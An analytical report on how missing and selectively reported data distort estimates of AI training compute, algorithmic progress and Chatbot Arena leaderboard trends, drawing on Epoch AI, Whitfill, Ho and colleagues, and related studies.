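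The audit is a preprint by a single author, and the way he chose the sample may have exaggerated the pattern. Costa included some systems because they had the records his analysis needed, and all 62 have at least one of the two values. If open models were included because they had compute figures and closed ones because they had horizons, the neat division in the table is partly a result of that selection. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, with data to May 2026, gives some support to this suspicion, because it has no compute figure for GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 or Gemma 4, all open-weight models from 2026. The complete coverage of open models in Costa's sample therefore doesn't extend to open models in general.

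Missing compute figures also affect counts of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives 70 notable base models for 2023, only 44 of which had a known compute value. Since 2010, the full count had grown by 12% a year and the count with compute values by 18%. If these rates continued, the full count would reach 155 in 2030 and the count with compute values would reach 140. Epoch AI considered this difference small compared with the other uncertainties in its projections.

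But if both rates continued until 2032, there would be more models with known compute than models in total. Some of the 18% growth therefore comes from the rising share of models for which Epoch AI had a compute value, rather than from growth in the number of models. If developers now disclose less and that share falls, the count of models with known compute will grow more slowly even if developers train just as many models.

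### Estimating compute from training details

When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, Epoch AI prefers to estimate it by counting operations. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the rule is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about four more. If the developer goes through the same data several times, D includes every pass. For a mixture of experts, N covers only the parameters that are active for each token. Using the total for Qwen3-235B-A22B would overstate its compute more than tenfold.

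The other direct method starts from the hardware:

C = n × t × p × u,

where n is the number of chips, t the training time in seconds, p the peak number of operations per second for each chip, and u the utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so utilisation in large training runs is usually between 30% and 50%. Epoch AI trusts this method less when it has to guess the utilisation.

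Meta published enough about Llama 2 70B to try both methods. According to Epoch AI's notes, Meta used 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak of about 312 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilisation of 40%, the calculation is

1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates would agree if the true utilisation were between 43% and 44%. They differ by about 9%, so the choice of method makes little difference for a well-documented model.

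The hardware formula is also useful when the only information is a leak. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Taking the shorter time with 30% utilisation gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the longer time with 50% gives 3.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's survey of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is inside this range. The range covers only the uncertainty about time and utilisation. If the leak was wrong about the number of chips, the estimate is wrong in the same proportion.

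Sometimes the only evidence of a model's training compute is a remark from its developer. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used this to derive a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4. That would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4, but Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ because it assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, the older model it outperformed.

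### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

For some closed models, nobody outside the developer knows the model's size, its training data or the hardware used to train it. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several of these models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, from their benchmark scores.

The procedure starts with models whose compute and scores are both known. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. In its simplest form the curve is

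s = σ(a(log C − k)),

where s is the score, σ is the same function as in the capability index, and a and k are constants for that benchmark. Solving for compute gives

log Ĉ = k + (1/a) log(s / (1 − s)),

where Ĉ is the compute that the curve assigns to a model with score s. Each benchmark yields one estimate, and Epoch AI takes the median.

The formula is sensitive near the top of the scale. A rise in the score from 95% to 97% moves the estimate of log C more than six times as far as a rise from 50% to 52%. On a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved, an unusual prompt or a few faulty questions can therefore change the estimate a lot.

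Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute, estimating their compute from the remaining models, and comparing the estimates with the true values. Four of the test cases were single models.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Inferred compute (FLOP) | Inferred ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
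| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family, the ratios for the family's three models were about 0.5, 3.2 and 1.2. Across all the models it tested, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI calls such estimates "fairly speculative" but useful. That seems right, since the average error is small compared with the factor of 38 between the largest and smallest models in the table.

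The method is meant for models whose compute is unknown, though, and the test couldn't include those. The method could do worse on models from closed companies if they have better algorithms or data than developers who publish, and this test wouldn't reveal it.

Better algorithms raise the compute estimates predictably. Suppose a new model trained with compute C performs as well as an older reference model would with E times as much compute, where E measures the improvement in algorithms. The curve is fitted only to the reference models, so it gives an estimate of Ĉ = E × C. If a company trains two models a year apart with the same compute, and its algorithms become three times as efficient in between, the estimated compute triples even though the true compute is unchanged. In a trend, the growth factor of inferred compute is the growth factor of true compute multiplied by that of efficiency.

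DeepSeek-V2 may be an example, since it reached its scores with unusually little compute and has the largest overestimate in the table. GPT-5 would probably be another. It was a better model than GPT-4.5, so its compute estimate from the curve would have been higher, but Epoch AI thinks it used less compute in pretraining.

Epoch AI took some precautions against this bias. It fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, though it thought the closed models it was estimating were probably even more efficient. It didn't apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and better algorithms would have inflated the result. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra compute when they answer and may score higher than expected from their training compute. The leading closed models of 2026 are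 reasoning models, so the method no longer covers the systems whose developers disclose the least.

Compute values inferred from benchmark scores also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts those scores. Suppose ten models have known compute, and a curve explains 80% of the variation in their scores on a benchmark. An analyst adds ten closed models with equally varied scores and reads their compute off the same curve. The new points lie exactly on the curve, so it now explains 90% of the variation. The relationship looks stronger, but the analyst has learned nothing new about compute. Epoch AI records how it obtained each compute value, so users can filter out the inferred ones.

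### Uncertainty and the newest models

Epoch AI gives its records a confidence label, which it interprets as a 90% interval. A "Confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth in either direction, a "Likely" value within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" value within a factor of about 31. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute takes about 8 months to grow by a factor of 3, about 17 months to grow by a factor of 10 and more than two years to grow by a factor of 31. A speculative value can therefore help to establish a trend over a decade, but it is of very little use for judging whether growth slowed last year.

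The confidence label in Epoch AI's table describes the most uncertain of a model's recorded values for compute, parameters and dataset size. A model can therefore have a label even if its compute is missing. For example, GPT-5.5 is marked "Likely" but has no compute figure.

That table has no compute figure for the leading closed models of early 2026 either, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Costa's sample has the same gap up to August. The three latest closed models with figures in the table date from the second half of 2025, and their values are all speculative.

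| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

Whether a value counts as missing also depends on how much guesswork a database's maintainers accept. Epoch AI's earlier survey gave Claude Opus 4 a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the table leaves its compute field empty. An analyst using the survey would have a compute value for one more closed model than an analyst using the table, even though Anthropic disclosed the same information to both.

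Epoch AI includes some models whose training compute is unknown. Its 2024 page *Large-Scale AI Models* noted that a list based on known compute would leave out Claude 3 and Sora, OpenAI's video model, so Epoch AI added models that had probably passed the threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The later survey of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that the EU AI Act uses to identify models with systemic risk, found 33. Several of them, including o1 and GPT-4.1, had no numerical estimate. Epoch AI listed another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out. Even a simple count can therefore be anywhere from about 33 to 55, or somewhat lower if some of the speculative entries are wrong.

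Epoch AI's *AI Models* defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released, so a model without a compute estimate can't be included. Leaving out the largest models would make recent growth in compute look slower than it was.

Uncertain estimates can have the opposite effect. An overestimate moves a model up a ranking by estimated compute, so the models at the top tend to have estimates that are too high. If estimates are less certain for recent models than for older ones, this error grows over time and makes the trend too steep. Nobody can tell from the database alone which effect is larger.

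The record for the largest training run is ambiguous in the same way as the flat parameter counts. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, 14 months after its release. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would have reached about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either companies stopped scaling up at that rate or someone did a larger run whose compute outsiders don't know.

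A pause is plausible. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, since a run that size would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Estimates of each company's total computing power can rule out some larger runs, but they don't show how the company divided it among its models. The fivefold average can't show whether there was a pause either, because it covers all the years since 2020 and one unusual year would change it only a little.

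The missing figures also make forecasts harder to check. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that developers would release around 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Nobody will be able to tell from the database whether that projection came true unless someone can estimate the training compute of the closed models released in 2026.

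## Can the rate of algorithmic progress be estimated from incomplete data?

To estimate algorithmic progress, researchers have to compare how well models perform with how much data and compute went into them, and developers increasingly withhold those figures. Even with complete records, it would be hard to tell how much of a model's improvement came from better algorithms and how much from more compute, because developers tend to change both at the same time.

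### The 2024 study and its method

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that most later estimates for language models start from, adapting it from a 2022 study of image recognition. The researchers collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and from their own tests of 25 models. They could use only about 231 of the models, because they needed a test result, a publication date, a parameter count and a dataset size for each, and papers often left out some of this information.

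They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word of a text. Earlier experiments had found that loss depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D roughly as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The larger β is, the faster the loss falls as the dataset grows.

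This formula has no place for better algorithms, so Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms work like extra parameters and extra data. If data efficiency grows at a steady rate, a model trained on D tokens in a later year performs like an older model trained on more than D tokens. They also dropped E, which their data estimated poorly. The formula then becomes

L = (A/N^α) e^(−α_Y T) + (B/D^β) e^(−β_Y T),

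where T is the time in years since a reference date, and α_Y and β_Y are the yearly rates at which each term shrinks when N and D stay the same. Dividing β_Y by β converts the yearly fall in loss into the growth in data that would have had the same effect.

The study's central estimates were β = 0.040 and β_Y = 0.036, so better algorithms had the same effect as data growing by 0.036/0.040 = 0.9 a year on a logarithmic scale. The corresponding estimates for parameters were 0.068 and 0.004, which give about 0.06. Since compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data, the two rates add up to 0.96, or a factor of e^0.96 ≈ 2.6 a year. The compute needed for a fixed loss would then halve every 8.7 months. The full analysis gave a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3.

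In this calculation, nearly all the progress comes from data efficiency, but the split isn't reliable. Neither α_Y nor β_Y was statistically significant on its own, and when one estimate was higher, the other was lower. The method also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of cleaner data.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their rate to a gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023. They cautioned that they had not observed a gain even half that large in their data. They also warned that algorithms had improved while scale increased, which made the two contributions hard to separate.

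Their sample also somewhat favors good results. When a paper described ten or more models, they left some out, giving priority to those with the lowest loss in each category. This would distort the trend if, for example, later papers tried more variants.

### Whitfill's criticism

The 2024 study assumes that the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, so two models from the same month with the same number of parameters and amount of data should have the same loss, whoever built them. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds this hard to believe because it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory all had equally good algorithms in 2025.

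Whitfill therefore adds a term ε for how much better or worse a developer's algorithms are than the average for the date. To keep the mathematics simple, he considers only the data term. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_Y T − βε.

Nobody observes ε, so an analyst can only regress ln L on ln D and T. If ε is unrelated to D, leaving it out only adds noise. But developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small experiments, so Whitfill expects ε and D to be related. If they are, the regression attributes some of the effect of algorithms to data, or the reverse.

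He proves that the error in β_Y/β, the estimated rate of progress, has the opposite sign to the correlation between ε and ln D. The proof assumes that datasets have grown over time, that more data improves performance, that algorithms have improved, and that the correlation isn't too strongly negative.

If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, models with large datasets perform well partly because of their algorithms, and the regression overestimates how much data helps. Because datasets have grown over the years, it also attributes too much of the improvement over time to data and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If those developers instead use less data than their rivals, the regression underestimates how much data helps and overestimates the rate of algorithmic progress.

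Whitfill suggests that companies that are good at collecting and preparing large datasets may also be good at designing algorithms, but that a company whose algorithms already put it ahead may see no reason to pay for a larger dataset. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, and it could differ between periods.

The proof also gives the size of the error:

error = −(r + s) × c/(V + c),

where r is the true rate of progress, s the yearly growth rate of datasets, c the covariance between ln D and ε, and V the variance of ln D around its trend over time. A negative c makes the denominator smaller, so overestimates can be larger than underestimates for a correlation of the same strength.

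Whitfill's simulation shows this asymmetry. He took the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, invented algorithm qualities for the models, and set the true rate of progress to 45% a year. The regression estimated only 16.5% a year when the correlation between quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that these numbers depend on how much he assumed quality varies between developers, so they show that the error can be large but not how large it actually is.

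### The disputed exponents

Whitfill also looked for evidence of the direction of the error. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithms fixed can't suffer from this bias, and they give a β of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 study. If 0.37 is right, dividing by 0.04 makes algorithmic progress look about nine times too fast. The growth in the log of data efficiency would fall from 0.9 a year to about 0.1, or from a gain of nearly 150% a year to one of 10%. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", since the two results could differ for many other reasons.

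Whitfill's own formulas suggest that selection can explain only part of the gap. In his model, selection multiplies the estimate of β by 1 + c/V, so c would have to be about −0.89V to turn 0.37 into 0.04. With this value and the estimated rate of 0.9, the error formula gives a true rate of r = 0.10 − 0.89s, which is positive only if datasets grew by less than about 12% a year. His simulation results imply that datasets in the sample grew by a factor of roughly 2.6 a year. If selection explained the whole gap, algorithms would therefore have become worse. With datasets growing at that speed, selection could make data look about half as powerful as it is, but not a ninth as powerful. This calculation relies on the simplifications in Whitfill's model, which ignores parameters.

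Ho and colleagues had already noticed the low exponents and offered a different explanation. Two well-known scaling laws, from 2020 and 2022, have very different exponents. Their predictions diverge sharply below about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute and above 10²² FLOP, but the two curves have similar slopes in between. About 80% of the models with known compute in the 2024 study had between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Most of the data therefore came from the range where high and low exponents are difficult to distinguish.

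Leaving out E, the part of the loss that more data can't remove, could also matter. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, of which 0.5 is due to a shortage of data. With β = 0.37, ten times as much data would reduce the 0.5 to 0.21 and the total loss to 2.71. An analyst who left out E and fitted a simple power law to the total loss would find an exponent of 0.04, about a ninth of the true value. Better algorithms work like extra data, so their estimated effect would shrink in the same proportion, and the ratio β_Y/β would still be about right.

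Ho and colleagues also considered this explanation but gave it little weight, because they found very similar exponents when they included E. That check may not be very informative if their data can't be used to estimate E well. The contrast between 0.37 and 0.04 is therefore weak evidence that the 2024 study overstated progress ninefold. The contrast isn't needed for Whitfill's more general point that the regression can be wrong in either direction and that we can't tell which from the data.

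Epoch AI, where Ho did this research, has since acknowledged in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that estimates of this kind depend on limited data and "dubious statistical assumptions". It adds that relaxing some of these assumptions could change the results by close to a factor of ten.

### What withholding adds

The bias Whitfill describes would exist even if every developer published every parameter count and dataset size, because it comes from how developers choose their resources. They also couldn't simply disclose an algorithm's quality as a figure.

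Withholding removes systems from the sample, which creates a further bias and can also change the one Whitfill describes. Suppose the closed companies have both the best algorithms and the largest datasets, so that algorithm quality and dataset size are positively correlated across all developers. If those companies stop publishing, an analyst can study only the remaining developers, among whom the correlation may be zero or negative. An estimate that was too low could then become too high, even if developers build their systems the same way as before.

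Missing systems also affect simpler methods. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a given level of capability falls. This is called catch-up progress because it describes developers reaching a level that someone else has already reached. Unlike the 2024 study, the estimate includes gains from training after pretraining, and it covers models from 2023 to 2025.

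The researcher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each capability level, the researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. The average slope, using subjective weights, was a reduction of about 60-fold a year, while the median was 16-fold. Taking other research into account, the researcher expected a reduction of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

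A model needs a compute figure to appear on one of these lines, which the researcher later acknowledged is a weakness. OpenAI's o1 was the first model to reach the capability level of xAI's Grok 3, and it plausibly used less compute. But nobody had a good estimate of o1's compute, so it was left out, and Grok 3, which used a great deal, became the starting point for that level. If o1 did use less, Grok 3 shouldn't have been on the line, and the slope would be less steep.

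An invented example shows how much one missing model can matter. Suppose that all these models have the same capability.

| Month | Training compute (FLOP) | In the record? |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 0 | 4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 12 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

An analyst using only the recorded models would conclude that the compute requirement fell by a factor of 100 in a year. With the missing model included, the model from month 0 no longer counts, because one that needed less compute had already reached the same level. The requirement fell from 1 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁴ in 14 months, a factor of 25, or about 16 a year (25^(12/14)).

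But the missing model could also be a late one. If a closed company had reached the same level in month 12 with 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the starting point in the record was correct, the true rate would be 400 times a year instead of 100. Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone study, would usually expect missing closed models to make such estimates too low. That is plausible if the leading companies have the most efficient methods and keep their compute secret. The direction of the bias depends on whether the missing models mostly belong near the start or the end of the lines, which nobody can check without compute figures.

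Shah also suspected that the result depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models widely thought to have used far more compute than their capabilities required. When the MIRI researcher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold, so Shah withdrew the objection. He still doubted the method, because the individual slopes ranged from almost no progress to a reduction of more than 19,000-fold a year, or far more with Grok 4 included. Even so, the two didn't disagree much about what would happen next. Shah's central forecast was that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient open model from September 2025, would fall about 13-fold within a year. He expected this target to overstate catch-up progress somewhat, partly because later models are more likely to be tuned to the tests.

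The extreme slopes arise because a short gap between release dates can turn an ordinary difference between companies into an enormous yearly rate. Ho and colleagues note in the Rosetta Stone study that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that were a trend, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 240 million, each year. The study's version of the catch-up method gave estimates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and they considered the method unreliable.

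### Within model families and across all models

The main estimate in the Rosetta Stone study, about sixfold a year, comes from a method that tries to separate algorithms from compute. Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability score, F its training compute, k the gain in capability from more compute, and b the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The result depends heavily on k. If compute adds little to capability, better algorithms must explain most of the improvement between old and new models.

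To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, such as Llama 2. Meta trained the models in each family with the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability should come from compute rather than algorithm quality, which avoids Whitfill's problem. The average over three Llama families was k = 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

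In an appendix, Ho and colleagues instead estimated k by fitting one line through all models with known compute. This gave k = 0.22 and much slower progress. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting one line across years attributes the gains from both to compute. This makes k too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this bias but included the estimate because it uses many more models.

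They also ran a regression on compute and release date together, as the 2024 study had done with loss. Its results imply that k was about 0.12.

| How k was estimated | k | Yearly fall in required compute (95% interval or range) |
|---|---|---|
| Within three Llama families | 0.168 | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7 times (1.1 to 6.5) |
| All models, allowing for release date | about 0.12 | 20 times (7 to 40) |

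Including the date in the regression controls for the average improvement of algorithms over time, but not for differences between developers at the same date. If the correct value of k is 0.168, the low estimate in the last row suggests that developers with better algorithms used less compute than their contemporaries. By Whitfill's theorem, the estimate of 20 times a year would then be too high. The contrast in exponents suggests a bias in the same direction for the 2024 study. But the evidence is weak, because the estimates of k differ among the three model families. Llama 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12, the same as the regression, and progress of 20 times a year. The older Llama and Llama 2 families give progress of about five and four times a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

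The estimates also depend on which models are used to measure Δb. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the most efficient algorithms of their time, instead of the most capable ones, the family-based estimate rose from 6× to 9× a year, and the estimate from all models rose from 2.7× to 3.5× a year.

Comparing models within a family avoids one kind of selection but depends more on disclosure. The developer must train several models in the same way and reveal enough to estimate the compute of each. All three families in the main estimate came from Meta, each with four models. If extra compute improves capability by a different amount at closed companies, perhaps because they have better data, the estimated rate doesn't apply to them.

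Ho and colleagues also had to guess which models to exclude because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a larger one. The compute of the final training run then leaves out much of the compute used to produce the model. Developers often don't disclose distillation, and Ho and colleagues think that even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may be partly distilled. Including models thought to be distilled added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and changed the estimate only slightly, to a factor of five per year. However, distillation they did not identify could affect both estimates.

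### What controlled experiments find

Whitfill suggests two ways to avoid the selection problem. Analysts could look for an event that changes how much compute a developer uses without affecting its algorithms. A late delivery of chips might qualify, if the company had no time to redesign its model and trained a smaller one with the algorithms it had already planned to use. Such events are hard to find in public data. Researchers could also run experiments in which they choose the compute and the algorithms themselves.

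In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested innovations from 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual savings, including those from replacing an older design with the transformer, gave a predicted efficiency gain of 21.7 times, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the savings reported for separate innovations in the literature can therefore overstate their combined effect.

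Even with generous allowances for innovations they hadn't tested, such as better data, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study. They found that much of the difference could be due to scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design, which processes text one word at a time, at several sizes up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. If the trend continued, the transformer would need several hundred times less compute than the LSTM at the compute levels of 2023.

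A change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data also became more valuable at larger scales. Together with the smaller innovations, this gave an extrapolated gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 times a year. The 2024 study's figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as high. Gundlach and colleagues say the difference may come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations, and errors in their own extrapolation.

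That extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. It extends results from tiny models to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and small errors in the slopes grow with the size of the extrapolation. Researchers have also spent much more effort on scaling transformers than LSTMs. If somebody found better settings for large LSTMs, the transformer's advantage would shrink, and so would the estimate of progress.

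The experiments and the observational data also lead to different estimates of the transformer's contribution. In the 2024 study, the transformer was equivalent to about 7 times as much compute (95% interval 3 to 46), or roughly a fifth of all progress on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% to it. In the 2024 statistical model, the transformer reduced the loss by a fixed proportion, so its advantage could hardly grow with scale. An innovation that becomes more valuable with compute would then look like steady progress over the years, only because developers used more compute each year.

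If efficiency gains from new algorithms depend on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress to estimate. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that use the same algorithms but more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly simpler transformer. A developer with little compute would also have gained much less from the innovations of this period than a large company did.

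Patel and Han (2026) ran a different experiment for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public dataset, then trained models using combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because the loss isn't comparable between models trained on different data. At the largest scale, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Changing both gave a 1.57-fold improvement per year.

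This is about half the yearly rate usually quoted from the 2024 study. Patel and Han think their experiment misses gains that appear only in larger models or with longer texts. They also tested only one recipe and one dataset per year, and different data could do better on other benchmarks. Their result supports the idea that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data, at least for small models. Larger models may benefit less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too.

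Several other estimates are close to the 2024 figure, but the agreement could be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the figure with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and with an estimate of about threefold based on the prices of open models. The price-based estimate concerns the cost of running models, which developers can reduce by distilling a large model into a small one, without the large model becoming cheaper to train.

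Experiments remove the bias that Whitfill identified, but researchers can only test methods they know about. Patel and Han used public recipes and datasets, so they measured progress in public knowledge. As with a disclosure lag, a constant gap between secret and public methods would leave the growth rate correct. But if secret methods went from twice to four times as efficient as public ones over two years, a 1.57-fold yearly improvement in public methods would mean about a 2.2-fold yearly improvement at the closed companies.

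## How does choosing which results to report change benchmark trends?

The best-documented case of selective reporting, in which a company publishes only its best scores, comes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Its operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. Beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one, and a 100-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes between the two.

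### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data from about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The public data left out models that developers were testing privately, so the researchers collected another 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. Based on their answers, 27 private models on the main leaderboard came from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Ten came from Google, seven from Amazon and none from a university. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. Several of Arena's own test models, for instance, answered OpenAI or Google.

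Developers could withdraw a private model without publishing its score. Singh and colleagues never saw the withdrawn scores, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

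### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose a company tests N equally good variants of a model. Different visitors vote on each one, so each score equals the true strength plus some luck. Let u be the standard deviation of the luck, and assume it follows a normal distribution. The probability that one score lies less than z standard deviations above the truth is Φ(z), and the probability that all N do is Φ(z)^N. The best score therefore exceeds the truth on average by

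u × ∫ z d[Φ(z)^N].

The integral has no simple formula for most values of N, but a computer can evaluate it.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56u |
| 5 | 1.16u |
| 10 | 1.54u |
| 27 | 2.00u |
| 50 | 2.25u |

A company that tests 27 variants and publishes only the best score can expect that score to be two standard deviations too high. One variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least that far too high by luck, but the chance that at least one of 27 will is 46%.

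To convert this into Arena points, we can estimate u as about 347/√n on the usual chess scale for a model that faces evenly matched opponents, where n is the number of votes. So u is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena requires, and a little over 6 after 3,000. The margins of error on Cohere's identical copies were about ±21 points, which also implies a u of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high after 1,000 votes each, or 13 points after 3,000.

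In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which roughly agrees with the formula's 14. Arena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies lay within each other's margins of error. This is correct, since two such scores should differ by about 12 points on average and these differed by 17. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish the higher of two scores gains from this ordinary noise.

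Singh and colleagues claimed a much larger effect from their simulations, but their paper is inconsistent about its size. In one place they put the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another at about 50 points from testing 20. Luck alone would produce even the smaller gain only if each score were based on fewer than 200 votes. With more votes, part of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

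### When the variants really differ

An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixed the effect of luck with the effect of a developer finding its best model. It argues that only the luck is an error, since benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find that model.

If measurement error and the variants' true strengths both follow normal distributions, it is easy to calculate how much of the winner's lead is luck. Let u be the standard deviation of the measurement error and d the standard deviation of the true strengths. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(u² + d²), and luck accounts for a share u²/(u² + d²) of the winner's lead over the average variant. This share shrinks as the variants differ more in true strength. Suppose u is 11 points and d is 25. The best of 20 variants will score about 51 points above the average one.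 About 8 of those points are luck, and the other 43 are a real advantage that users will notice if the company releases that variant.

This defence requires the company to release the variant that earned the score. Meta didn't do so at first with Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model was customised for human preference. The operator then added the version that anyone could download to the leaderboard. The original score may have been accurate, but it was for a different system from the one most people would use.

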